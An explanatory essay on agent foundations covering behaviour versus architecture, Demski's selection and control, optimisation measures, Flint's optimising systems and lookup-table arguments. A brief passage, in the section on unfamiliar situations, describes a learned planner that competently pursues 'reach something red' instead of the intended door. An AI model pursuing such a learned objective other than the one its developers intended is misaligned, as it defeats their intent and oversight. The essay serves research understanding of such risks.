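# Selection and Control: Agent-like Behaviour and Agent-like Architecture in AI Systems

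## What does it mean to act like an agent, or to be built like one?

An agent, in the everyday sense, is something that acts for reasons. A person who drives home the long way because a flood has closed the bridge has a destination, knows something about the roads, and picks a route on that basis. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply the word to machines in two senses. Some call a machine an agent if it keeps bringing about a certain outcome even when something gets in the way. Others reserve the word for a machine with particular parts inside, such as a stored goal and a means of comparing options. Since 2019 a small field called agent foundations, which looks for a mathematical account of what agents are, has asked whether a machine that reliably acts like an agent must also have those parts. People who work on AI safety care about the answer because it is much easier to watch what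 a trained AI system does than to find out how it does it.

### Two ways out of a maze

Two programs each steer a small robot out of a maze. The first follows the wall on the robot's right and stores nothing about where the robot has been. The second explores the maze, maps every junction and the passages between them, then works out the shortest route on that map and steers the robot along it.

Engineers raced both kinds of robot in New York in 1979. IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979) reported that the $1,000 grand prize went to Moonlight Flash, a wall follower, with a run of 30.04 seconds. The route along the right-hand wall was 15.83 metres, compared with 8 metres for the shortest route, but the robot was fast and cut its corners well. The same team also entered Moonlight Express, which mapped the junctions on its first run and took the shortest route on its second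 and third, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The amazing micromice* (1979). Someone watching only the exit would have had little reason to think the two robots were different in kind.

The wall follower and the mapping program behave differently in a maze with a loop. If a wall follower starts beside a block of wall that touches no other wall, it circles the block forever. If it starts at the entrance, it can follow the outer wall to any exit in that wall, but it can still miss a goal in the middle of the maze. When the mapping program comes back to a junction that is already on its map, it tries another passage. The organisers of later contests moved the goal from the edge of the maze to the centre, a change that *Moonlight Special*, a history of one of the 1979 robots, attributes to the wall follower's win.

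Both programs are policies. A *policy* is any rule that determines a system's next action from what it has observed so far. It can be written as aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ), where π is the policy, the o's are observations and aₜ is the action at step t. Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail, deliberately uses this neutral word in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) for anything that may or may not be an agent.

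The *behaviour* of a policy is only this dependence of actions on observations. Two policies behave alike if they give the same action for every possible history, however they arrive at it. Dovetail's page *Behavior versus structure* compares them to quicksort and bubble sort, which sort a list into the same order by quite different steps. The extreme case is a *lookup table*, which stores one action for every history. In principle, a table could copy either maze program exactly. But if the robot has three sensors that each report wall or no wall, it can get eight readings at a step, and the table needs 8²⁰ rows, more than a billion billion, for the twentieth step alone.

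*Architecture* means how a system's computation is organised by function, for example which part stores a map and which part picks a route. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for the layout of a neural network's layers. "Network design" is a clearer name for that layout, since two networks with identical layers can carry out different computations.

The mapping program has several functional parts that the wall follower lacks. Its *objective*, the standard it uses to score options, is a short route to the exit. Its map is a *world model*, information inside the system that it uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to actions, such as which junction it will reach if it turns left. It finds the route through *search*, a process that takes an objective and returns an option that scores well on it. Searching over sequences of actions using a world model is called *planning*.

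A program can search without trying every option in turn. The mapping program could write a zero on the exit square, a one on the squares next to it, a two on the squares next to those, and so on until the numbers reach the robot, which then follows the decreasing numbers to the exit. This finds a shortest route without listing the alternatives. The alignment researcher John Wentworth stresses this point in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He defines a search process as a part of the system that takes a goal, from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan. Under this definition, a program that can only find its way to one exit would barely qualify as having a search process.

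### The parts of an agent

Altair's group uses a three-part picture of agent architecture. A world model starts with no information about which world the system is in and improves as observations arrive. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. Some representation of values then determines which predicted outcome is best, and the system takes the corresponding action. Another of the group's pages, *Agent*, adds a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and channels for input and output.

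The group has an informal reason for expecting these parts. An action that helps in one environment can do harm in another, so a system that gets good results across many environments must have some way to tell which one it is in and choose accordingly. That looks like a world model with something attached that makes choices.

These parts don't have to be separate. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint described a program that blends them. It starts with a draft plan and randomly samples a batch of possible worlds. It then adjusts the plan towards what would work in each world, giving more weight to worlds that fit the observations, and repeats the process. Flint argued that in the long run the program should reach the same plan as one that first inferred what the world was like and then planned, though it would generally need more computation. Yet it never stores an overall model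 of the world in memory.

An older and narrower definition has shaped most of the debate. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. In their words, "Whether a system is an optimizer is a property of its internal structure". A bottle cap dependably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. By the same test, the mapping program is an optimiser and the wall follower is not, even in a maze where they take identical paths.

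The definition does not require a world model, so it covers things few people would call agents. The procedure that trains a neural network counts, because it searches for numbers that make the network score well. The definition also excludes everything that steers towards a result by feedback without searching. Abram Demski objected to this exclusion in *Selection vs Control* (2019).

### What training settles and what it leaves open

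Engineers can look up how the maze programs work, but they mostly cannot do so for a neural network, which is why theorems about architecture are needed. The difficulty comes from how networks are made.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. *Training* sets the weights, which start out random. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from what the engineers wanted, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number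 of times. The engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the network design, but not the individual weights. The measure of error usually depends only on the outputs, so a set of weights that plans and a set that follows a rule of thumb get the same score if they give the same outputs on the training examples.

Even in tiny networks, the same behaviour can come from different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Small changes to the settings or the random starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training examples. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. If the algorithm is this hard to predict for simple addition, we have little hope of guessing it for a system that writes software.

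Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers cannot interpret the raw weights, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, so engineers commonly train *probes*, small models that try to read a given fact from the activations. For instance, a probe might test whether a maze-running network encodes the position of the exit.

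*Mesa-optimiser* is Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. The prefix comes from a Greek word they gloss as "below", because the network sits one level below the training procedure. Its objective is whatever happened to work during training, which may differ from the one the engineers wrote down.

### Four combinations

Behaviour and architecture can vary separately, which makes four cases.

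| | Built like an agent | Not built like an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaves like an agent** | A satnav that finds a new route when a road closes | A houseplant that bends towards the window |
| **Does not behave like an agent** | The same satnav with a map of the wrong city | A bottle cap |

The plant is the more familiar of the two mixed cases. If you turn its pot, it bends back towards the light over the following days. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats: they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, although no single part of them seems to hold a target. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a plant carries out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance.

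The satnav with the wrong map is easier to overlook. It still takes in a destination and returns the best route it can find, but the driver who follows it ends up in one dead end after another. All its searching happens inside its world model. If the model does not match the streets, the search may achieve nothing outside, as a commenter on Demski's essay observed. The search may also achieve nothing if the plan never reaches the controls, as when a chess computer finds the winning move every time but never wins a game because its screen is broken.

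The table makes the cases look more clear-cut than they are. Altair's group wants to measure how much agent structure a system has, on a scale from a lookup table, which has none, to an ideal agent. The group expects most policies to score close to zero.

### Why unfamiliar situations matter

Two programs with the same record on a set of mazes are equally good on those mazes, so someone choosing between them for that task has no reason to look inside. Architecture matters for mazes that haven't been tried, because the machinery inside a system determines its response to every input, including untested ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a research note written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a parallel with human honesty. It defines a person as behaviourally honest if they usually speak truthfully, and as mechanistically honest if they care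 about the truth. An employer cannot tell which kind of honesty an employee has until the employee has something to gain by lying.

Dovetail goes further and holds that a system with agent-like structure will behave like an agent in general, whereas a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first is too strong as stated, since the satnav with the wrong map has the structure and still fails. A planner can compute a new answer for a situation that neither it nor its designer has met, but whether that answer is good depends on its world model and on whether new observations can correct the model.

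One reason the 2019 paper on learned optimisation focuses on search, according to a co-author's reply to Demski, is how systems cope with novelty. The co-author argued that, given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while one that only steers by feedback seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, and mazes suggest why. A wall follower needs only a small change to escape from loops. It picks a fixed compass direction and heads that way until it hits an obstacle. It then follows the obstacle's edge, keeping a running total of the angles it has turned through, and leaves the edge once it faces the chosen direction again and the total is back at zero. This method, the Pledge algorithm, gets a robot out of any finite flat maze from any starting point inside, without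 a map or any comparison of routes. However, it can't get a robot from outside the maze to a goal within it. A rule of thumb can therefore handle many cases that defeated an earlier one, yet fail at a task that a person would think closely related.

The presence of a planner inside a system also does not determine the planner's goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of them. In new mazes with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may go to the doors, navigate skilfully to the red objects every time, or simply fail. If it goes to the red objects, its competence has carried over to the new mazes, but it is not pursuing the objective the engineers intended. Many of the safety arguments about learned planners start from this possibility.

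### From 2019 to 2024

The debate took its present form in June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues published their definition. Demski responded within the month by dividing optimisation into selection, which tries out explicit options and outputs one, and control, which uses feedback to steer along a single path. In a short post the same year, Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on the definition paper, asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

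In September 2021 Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposed understanding agents through theorems that show what all systems in a given class that pass some performance test must have in common. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth then explained that September what he would accept as a solution, and he ruled out proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had those parts.

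Altair took up the problem in early 2024 with a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The write-up that April describes a policy and an environment that exchange actions and observations, and sketches the kind of limit a theorem might establish. As policies are required to run longer, perform better and have shorter descriptions, the ones that still qualify should show more agent structure. Altair declined to call this even a conjecture, because most of the quantities in it, including the degree of agent structure, were still undefined, and added that a disproof would be just as exciting.

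## What is the difference between selection and control?

Abram Demski thought the word "optimiser" covered two quite different things. In *Selection vs Control*, published on 2 June 2019, he called them *selection* (trying out explicit options) and *control* (steering by feedback). Hubinger and colleagues had just reserved "optimiser" for systems that search internally for options that score well, which included selection but left out control. Demski wrote that this choice wasn't obviously right. He gave examples of selection and control but had no formal definition of either. He tried several possible definitions and found a counterexample to each.

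### A delivery route and a missile

Demski's model case of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for problems with too many possible answers to check. Suppose a delivery van has to visit thirty addresses by the shortest route. The program starts with the addresses in an arbitrary order, then repeatedly swaps two of them and calculates the length of the new route. If the new route is shorter, the program keeps it. It sometimes keeps a longer route too, because otherwise it could get stuck on a poor route that no single swap can improve. It accepts longer routes less often as it runs. After about a million attempts, it outputs one route for the van to drive, having only calculated the lengths of the others.

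His central example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect where the heat is coming from, and its fins turn to bring it back on course. The missile makes many corrections, but it flies only once, so it can't try other paths and compare them.

| | Simulated annealing | Heat-seeking missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Which options can it try?** | Any route, one after another | One flight path |
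| **What feedback arrives?** | The full length of every route it tries | Partial readings on the way, and the result only when it is too late to change it |
| **Do choices affect later ones?** | No. A route's length is the same whatever the program tried before | Yes. A wrong turn puts some paths out of reach |
| **What counts?** | Only the route it outputs | Every correction |

The simplest selection process is a filter, such as a pass-or-fail exam. Demski points out that a filter can't optimise very much because it runs only once. Natural selection filters again in every generation, which makes it far more powerful.

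### Optimisation power

The annealing program and the missile both reach results that would be very unlikely by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had turned that idea into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal in question, then work out what share of them is at least as good as the outcome the system reached:

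optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

The logarithm gives the answer in bits, and each extra bit means the target is half the size. A program that lists 1,024 routes and outputs the shortest scores 10 bits, because one route in 1,024 is that good and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

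Plain counting works only for a finite list, and it treats every outcome on the list as equally likely. The 2023 essay therefore also gives a version with a probability in place of the share:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, by default)

"By default" means that the system does nothing, or takes some standard action. Yudkowsky had described his number in much the same way, as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser around. (The terms still vary. Dovetail counts "bits of optimization" and keeps "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time.)

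A thermostat might hold a room within a one-degree band. If the room would otherwise be equally likely to end up anywhere in a 16-degree range, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of landing in the band without the thermostat, so the thermostat scores 4 bits. With a 32-degree range it scores 5 bits, even though it did exactly the same thing. The range depends on what you imagine in the thermostat's place, which might be a heater that stays off, one that has jammed on, or one that somebody switches at random. You can't determine which alternative to use from measurements of the room, because they cover only what happened with the thermostat in place.

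Demski separates selection from control mainly because he considers assessing a selection process "fairly objective" and assessing a controller "very subjective". With a selection process, you can inspect the options and the scoring rule, and compare the output with an option drawn at random. With a controller, you have to imagine the paths it didn't take, and you may also have to guess its goal, since a controller doesn't have to store one.

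I would put the contrast a little less strongly if the list itself is open to dispute.

If we add 1,024 absurd routes to the program's list, the same output scores 11 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to reflect mostly the size of the problem. Still, anyone can read the list and argue about what belongs on it.

For a controller, the measure of optimisation depends mostly on the default. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default is essentially the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default has to make tacos likelier in Berkeley. But to build such a default, you must already know what makes some outcomes easier than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to capture.

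Comparing a system with its own absence can also give the wrong answer about whether it is optimising. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, criticised definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if the goal would fare worse without it. The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which gives Demski much of the credit for it. Water would spill without the cap, so these definitions wrongly count the cap as an optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added that the test can also miss real optimisers. He borrowed the idea from thought experiments about people who are to blame for an act although they could not have done otherwise. In a thermostat version, a backup might take over the moment the main thermostat fails. The room would stay just as warm without the main thermostat, so it scores zero bits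 even though it is controlling the temperature.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

If control counts as optimisation, the definition needs a way to exclude the bottle cap. Demski approached this by asking when a powerful control process becomes an agent, and he gave five examples in rough order.

A bottle cap has no real sensors or moving parts. It may do its job very well, but always in the same predictable way. (One commenter objected years later that a cap pushes back harder as the pressure inside rises, which arguably makes it a simple controller until it breaks.) Yudkowsky described a similar case, a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to say that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. In his view, talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take to get there.

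A thermostat has a sensor, something it can switch on and off, and a rule that links the two. Ordinary thermostats store the target temperature. Demski imagines one with many sensors and many ways of acting, connected so intricately that no single part stores the target. He sees plants in roughly this way, and is willing to call them relatively agent-like.

The guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks the target's position, and it may even represent its objective within that model. But it probably gets its steering commands from a formula, without comparing manoeuvres. Demski said he wasn't sure about actual missiles, but proportional navigation, a common rule in real ones, fits his description of the steering. With this rule, the missile turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, such a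 missile is not an optimiser and has no goal of its own, however good its model.

A chess program is a controller too, because it has to play each game well and can't take a move back. It chooses each move by search, though, evaluating many before it plays one. Demski says this is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller, and he agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that the system is an optimiser. But he thinks things become agent-like somewhere before this stage.

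The missile is the hardest example to classify with a single dividing line, because it could have a world model without a search process. The two often occur together, as they do in the mapping program in the maze. Demski suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and complicated feedback systems a high one, whether or not they search, but he did not propose a formula.

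### How selection and control combine

A controller that uses search usually searches over a model of its surroundings, so it can be judged both on how well it searches the model and on how well it acts in the surroundings themselves. Suppose a chess robot's camera mistakes a bishop for a pawn. Its search may find the best move for the position in memory, but that move may lose the actual game. The robot would then have done well as a selector but badly as a controller. Demski sees the distinction between selection and control in such cases as the distinction between a map and the territory it describes, and he says it annoys him when people blur it.

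Selection can also produce a controller. Engineers often train a neural network to steer a robot by running it in a physics simulation, where each trial uses few resources. Evolution does something similar by trying out bodies in the real world. The essay *Optimisation* draws a related distinction between behaviour shaped by past selection, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria, and behaviour guided by predictions, such as a hacker's search for a way into a secure system. A person who sees only the good result can easily credit the bacteria with foresight, or overlook how much trial and error produced their resistance.

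The third combination arises because a good search has to decide what to try next, which is itself a control problem. An oil company that drills test wells can't recover the money it spends on a dry one, so it has to use the results from earlier wells to choose each site. Similarly, a program can't recover the computing time it uses on each evaluation. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms build a model of where good options are likely to be. A program could go further and search that model to plan its next test, but this is worthwhile only when each test takes a lot of computing time.

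A modern chess program can contain all of these layers. A training procedure selects its weights. The trained program then controls its side of a game, searches for each move, and follows a rule for which line of play to examine next. So whether the program is an example of selection or control depends on which layer you mean.

### Three attempts at a definition

Demski next looked for a feature that would separate the two clusters cleanly. Selection seems to get perfect feedback, since an annealing program can measure any route exactly, while a missile learns its final result too late. He imagined making options harder and harder to check. A program that can check options without any effort can check them all and output the best. At the other extreme, where it can check nothing, it has to commit to one option and make it a good one, which is pure control.

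But many searches have poor feedback. Neural network training estimates the error from a small batch of examples at each step. A chess program can't look up the true value of a move, so it looks several moves ahead and makes a rough estimate of the resulting position. Demski still counts both as selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

A commenter who builds control systems thought this account had things backwards, because it made control sound like a fallback for those who lack the resources to search. If a hot tub is at 60°F and you want it at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off beats leaving it on until the water is warm. On this view, people search only when they don't yet know which way their actions will push things. Demski replied that search works best in games like chess, where the rules are fully known. Both are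 right about their own examples. Everybody has a formula for heating a hot tub, but nobody has one that turns a chess position into the best move, even though the rules settle what each move does.

Another possible test is whether a choice changes the options available later. Turning left changes which paths a missile can take next, whereas an annealing program can return to any route and find its length unchanged. Demski's counterexample is the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler faces a row of machines with different average payouts and doesn't know which is best. Playing one machine doesn't alter any of them, so by this test the gambler's task is selection. Demski calls it control because the gambler keeps every win and pays for every loss. Each pull gives information but also costs money, and the difficulty is deciding when to stop experimenting.

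That suggested a third test, which Demski liked best. An *offline* algorithm has to be good only at the end, while an *online* algorithm has to be acceptable all the way through. Terrible performance during a network's first million steps of training is fine in a laboratory, but it would bother customers on a live website. Under this test, the bandit problem correctly counts as control. Demski also thought the test explained a confusion in AI research about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers originally had an online learner in mind, but they now mostly use the method offline to produce a finished agent, so he was less surprised when simpler methods that try out settings and compare the scores beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

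Demski uses evolution as a counterexample to the online test. Evolution never finishes, and each generation has to survive, so it looks like an online process, yet he regards it as obviously selection. Commenters were less sure. One observed that evolution's feedback is noisy, that each generation can only vary what the last one left, and that there is no final output other than the process itself. On that account, evolution fails nearly every item on Demski's own checklist. The counterexample depends on the intuition that evolution belongs with annealing, and a reader without that intuition could keep the online test and classify evolution as control.

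Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, raises a similar doubt. A commenter on *Optimisation* pointed out that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that you can see it as choosing among all the possible small steps from its current position. This is true, but only in a very loose sense of "trying options", since the procedure calculates the best direction without taking the other steps.

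### Two kinds of analysis

Demski later considered that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, so the same system could be analysed both ways. When we call something selection, we are claiming that it works by trying options and evaluating each one. The term control tells us much less about how a system works internally and more about how well it does its job.

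A procedure that trains a network to recognise tumours can be viewed from inside as a search through possible weights. Viewed from outside, it gets only one attempt, because it delivers a single network, which matters for how well it does on patients who weren't in the training data. Engineers already take this outside view whenever they measure how well a network generalises. A controller can also be viewed from inside, by looking for the parts that hold its beliefs, goals and plans. Decision theorists do this even for controllers that have no such parts, by asking what the parts would look like if they existed. A chess program can be viewed from outside as a player in a real game, or from inside as a search through a tree of moves.

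A co-author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation endorsed this reading. The paper distinguishes the objective that a trained system represents internally from the objective that its behaviour appears to serve. According to the co-author, the first comes from viewing the system as selection and the second from viewing it as control. The co-author also conceded that the damage comes from behaviour and that a distinction based on behaviour alone would be good to have, but said the team had not been able to find one.

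Demski ended the essay "somewhat confused" about the distinction. A later reviewer counted it among a dozen or two ideas that should fit into a full theory, although it wasn't yet clear how.

### Optimisation from the outside

Another reviewer of the essay argued that its valuable part was the difference between structure and behaviour, not Demski's two definitions. The reviewer preferred to distinguish *internal* optimisation, which is search inside a system, from *external* optimisation, which is a system's tendency to bring something about, whatever goes on inside it. With this distinction, there is no need to decide whether evolution or the bandit counts as selection or control. It does require an account of external optimisation that doesn't refer to the system's internals, and for that the reviewer turned to Flint (2020), *The ground of optimization*.

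Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, towards a smaller set, the *target set*. It keeps moving towards the same target set after a disturbance. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on, so a building site counts as one system that includes the builders, the bricks and the half-finished house. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

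Flint's simplest worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It stores a guess x and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the guess. If the guess is 1, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, which is closer to the square root of two. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

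The basin here is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the computer can store. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If the guess is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess diverges. The example still works, and it illustrates Flint's more general remark that every basin has an edge.

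Billiard balls don't meet the definition, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, because a small push leaves it in a new orbit. The definition also excludes the bottle cap, without considering its internal structure. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out does not go back in.

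A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition, and Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot added to the system with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The larger system copes with more kinds of disturbance, so it optimises more robustly. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* also counts such simple systems, but describes agents as the more interesting class.

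Flint adds two measures to robustness. *Duality* is how far you can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. You can separate a robot from the vase it moves, but a tree, which grows back even from a stump, has no part that optimises the rest. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase to another shelf, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Retargetability is especially useful for comparing behaviour with architecture because it resembles Wentworth's requirement that a search process accept a range of goals, although Flint's version concerns how the whole system responds to disturbance.

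Flint's approach avoids the choice between 4 and 5 bits for the thermostat, because you can open a window and see whether the temperature recovers. Someone still has to decide which disturbances to try and how small the target set must be. The definition gives no threshold for size, and the reviewer who favoured it asked whether a target set with just one state fewer than the basin would qualify.

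The reviewer also thought that internal optimisation was a special case of external optimisation. The satnav with the wrong map is an obvious difficulty for this view, since it searches but achieves nothing on the road. The reviewer answered that the search pushes the computer's own memory towards a narrow set of states, so it counts as external optimisation if you draw the boundary of the system around the computer.

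A commenter then offered a harder case, a program that optimises in one go. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10, it computes the slope, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and gets x = 3. It makes no first guess or series of improvements that anyone could disturb. This is search in the broader sense that Wentworth uses, because the program takes an objective and returns the option that scores best, but it isn't selection in Demski's sense, because the program never tries a second option. Anyone who expects a search process inside a network to contain a list of candidates could miss something like this.

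### Searching the map and searching the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth offers his own explanation of what lies behind the distinction. He describes a pile of rocks from which you want the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. You could put each rock on a balance, throw it away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. Or you could weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first runs it on the world and the second runs it on a model of the world.

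The spreadsheet takes more work to make and adds new sources of error, such as the scale drifting or you forgetting which rock was number 212. But you can make it before you know what the task is, then reuse it to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth compares this to a street map, which is too much work to make for one journey but worth having for thousands. He suggests that this is why searching a map feels more agent-like than what a thermostat does, and it gives a reason to expect world models in systems that face many different tasks.

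Wentworth claims that the distinction between selection and control is usually best understood as one between map and territory. He argues that paths not taken exist only in a model, so a well-defined set of options does too. This fits the thermostat, whose 16-degree and 32-degree baselines come from two different models of the room. His own example of rocks is harder to fit. Someone who tests rocks one by one on a balance is trying explicit options and keeping the best, which is selection by Demski's description, but the tests happen in the territory. Demski's missile is the reverse case if it has a model of its target and steers by a formula, since it would then be control that uses a map. The two distinctions overlap a good deal, but neither can replace the other.

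Real systems also switch between selection and control. One commenter gave the example of a missile that follows GPS to the right area and then finds the target with its sensors. Another doubted that the two differ in kind, since a spreadsheet is as much a physical object as a rock.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) applies Demski's terms to people. Ngo suggests that an intelligent agent may hold a detailed picture of how it wants the world to be, and steer towards it, without being able to score every possible world. An architect with a cathedral in mind works like this. Ngo thinks control describes agents well when they are close to their goal, as when a chief executive keeps a company on course. A school student who wants to run a company one day is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first select a plan. Selection then seems to be the outer loop, with control inside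 it, but Ngo places both inside a further loop of control. He argues that the student's standards for choosing a plan come from the way people constantly adjust their lives to protect an idea of who they are.

A commenter replied that the student's choice was control by Demski's standards from the beginning, because the student gets only one career. A dancer, for example, would be using selection if they learned half a dozen dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the one the coach liked best. The commenter reads Demski's essay more strictly than Ngo does, counting a choice as selection only if someone has actually tried the options. Ngo uses "selection" for any choice between plans, including plans that the student only imagines.

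## Must a system that behaves like an agent be built like one?

When Scott Garrabrant asked this question in 2019, he admitted that it was badly specified. He didn't know what "agent-like behaviour" or "agent-like architecture" should mean, and he mostly doubted that any definitions would make the claim both true and useful. He still thought the question was worth pursuing, because doing so might show what the two phrases should mean.

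Garrabrant wanted two independent descriptions, one of what a program does and one of how it works inside, that fit the same programs. They need to be independent because if agent-like behaviour meant whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the behaviour would imply the architecture by definition and we would learn nothing. For the architecture, he suggested a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

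### Inside the program, behind it, or in how you found it

Garrabrant's longer conjecture is that if you come across a program that behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in the causal history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

He compared this to the claim that correlation does imply causation. A reliable correlation always has some causal explanation, but the cause may be something other than the two things measured. People carrying umbrellas tend to have wet shoes because rain causes both. Selecting a sample can also create a correlation. If a college admits students for either high grades or sporting talent, its athletes may have lower grades than its other students, even if grades and talent are unrelated among applicants.

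How a program was found matters in cases like this one. Imagine a program that prints every possible lookup table, one after another. One of those tables plays superb chess, though neither the printing program nor its history contains anything about chess. To find that table among an astronomical number of bad ones, you would need some way of recognising good play, so the agent-like part is whatever finds the table.

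A commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. The wasp doesn't seem to search, but natural selection tested a great many routines on its ancestors. If that counts as search, and the ancestors' surroundings count as a world model, then the conjecture is close to guaranteed to be true, since hitting a specific target requires information about it. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution can't get much beyond wasp-like behaviour unless it produces an optimiser inside the animal.

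The longer conjecture is easier to defend, but it is of little use for understanding a trained neural network. The training procedure is already an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so every trained network has an optimiser in its causal history. Someone who wants to know whether the network itself plans needs a version of the conjecture about the program alone, and lookup tables are a much bigger problem for that version.

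### The lookup table

A lookup table can copy any planner for a fixed number of steps, with no goal or search inside it. The cost is its size. Suppose a robot can receive four different observations at each step and has to act for 20 steps. The table needs 4 rows for the first step, 16 for the second, 64 for the third and so on:

4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4²⁰ = (4²¹ − 4) ÷ 3 = 1,466,015,503,700

That is about 1.5 trillion rows. If the robot has four possible actions, each row takes two bits, so the table fits on a 500-gigabyte disk. A table for 40 steps needs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ rows, roughly a trillion times as many.

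Something also has to fill in the rows. If you filled the 20-step table at random, the chance of matching a given planner throughout would be 1 in 4 to the power of 1.5 trillion. Garrabrant didn't accept the table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce a good one might be to use an agent-like architecture to search for it. Chess programs already use such tables for endings with few pieces. Years before the game, a computer searches backwards from every checkmate and stores the result for each position. A program can then play those endings perfectly by looking up the answer.

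Ned Block had already described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A team writes down every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party talks sense, and the machine stores them all. When you type something, it finds the stored conversations that begin exactly as yours has, picks one and types its next line. It would talk sensibly whatever you said, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

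Block argued that the same isn't true of every machine that people design. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. People who build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems don't think of its answers in advance. He compared his machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that this person is good at chess.

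McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that an hour of conversation would need a tree of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. His own figures of 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn and 50 turns give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest units physicists use. He also disputed Block's account of where the table would come from. Given a working computational model of a person, an automatic procedure could unroll it into a table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argued that this table would be an optimised version of the model and just as intelligent, although it could converse for only an hour.

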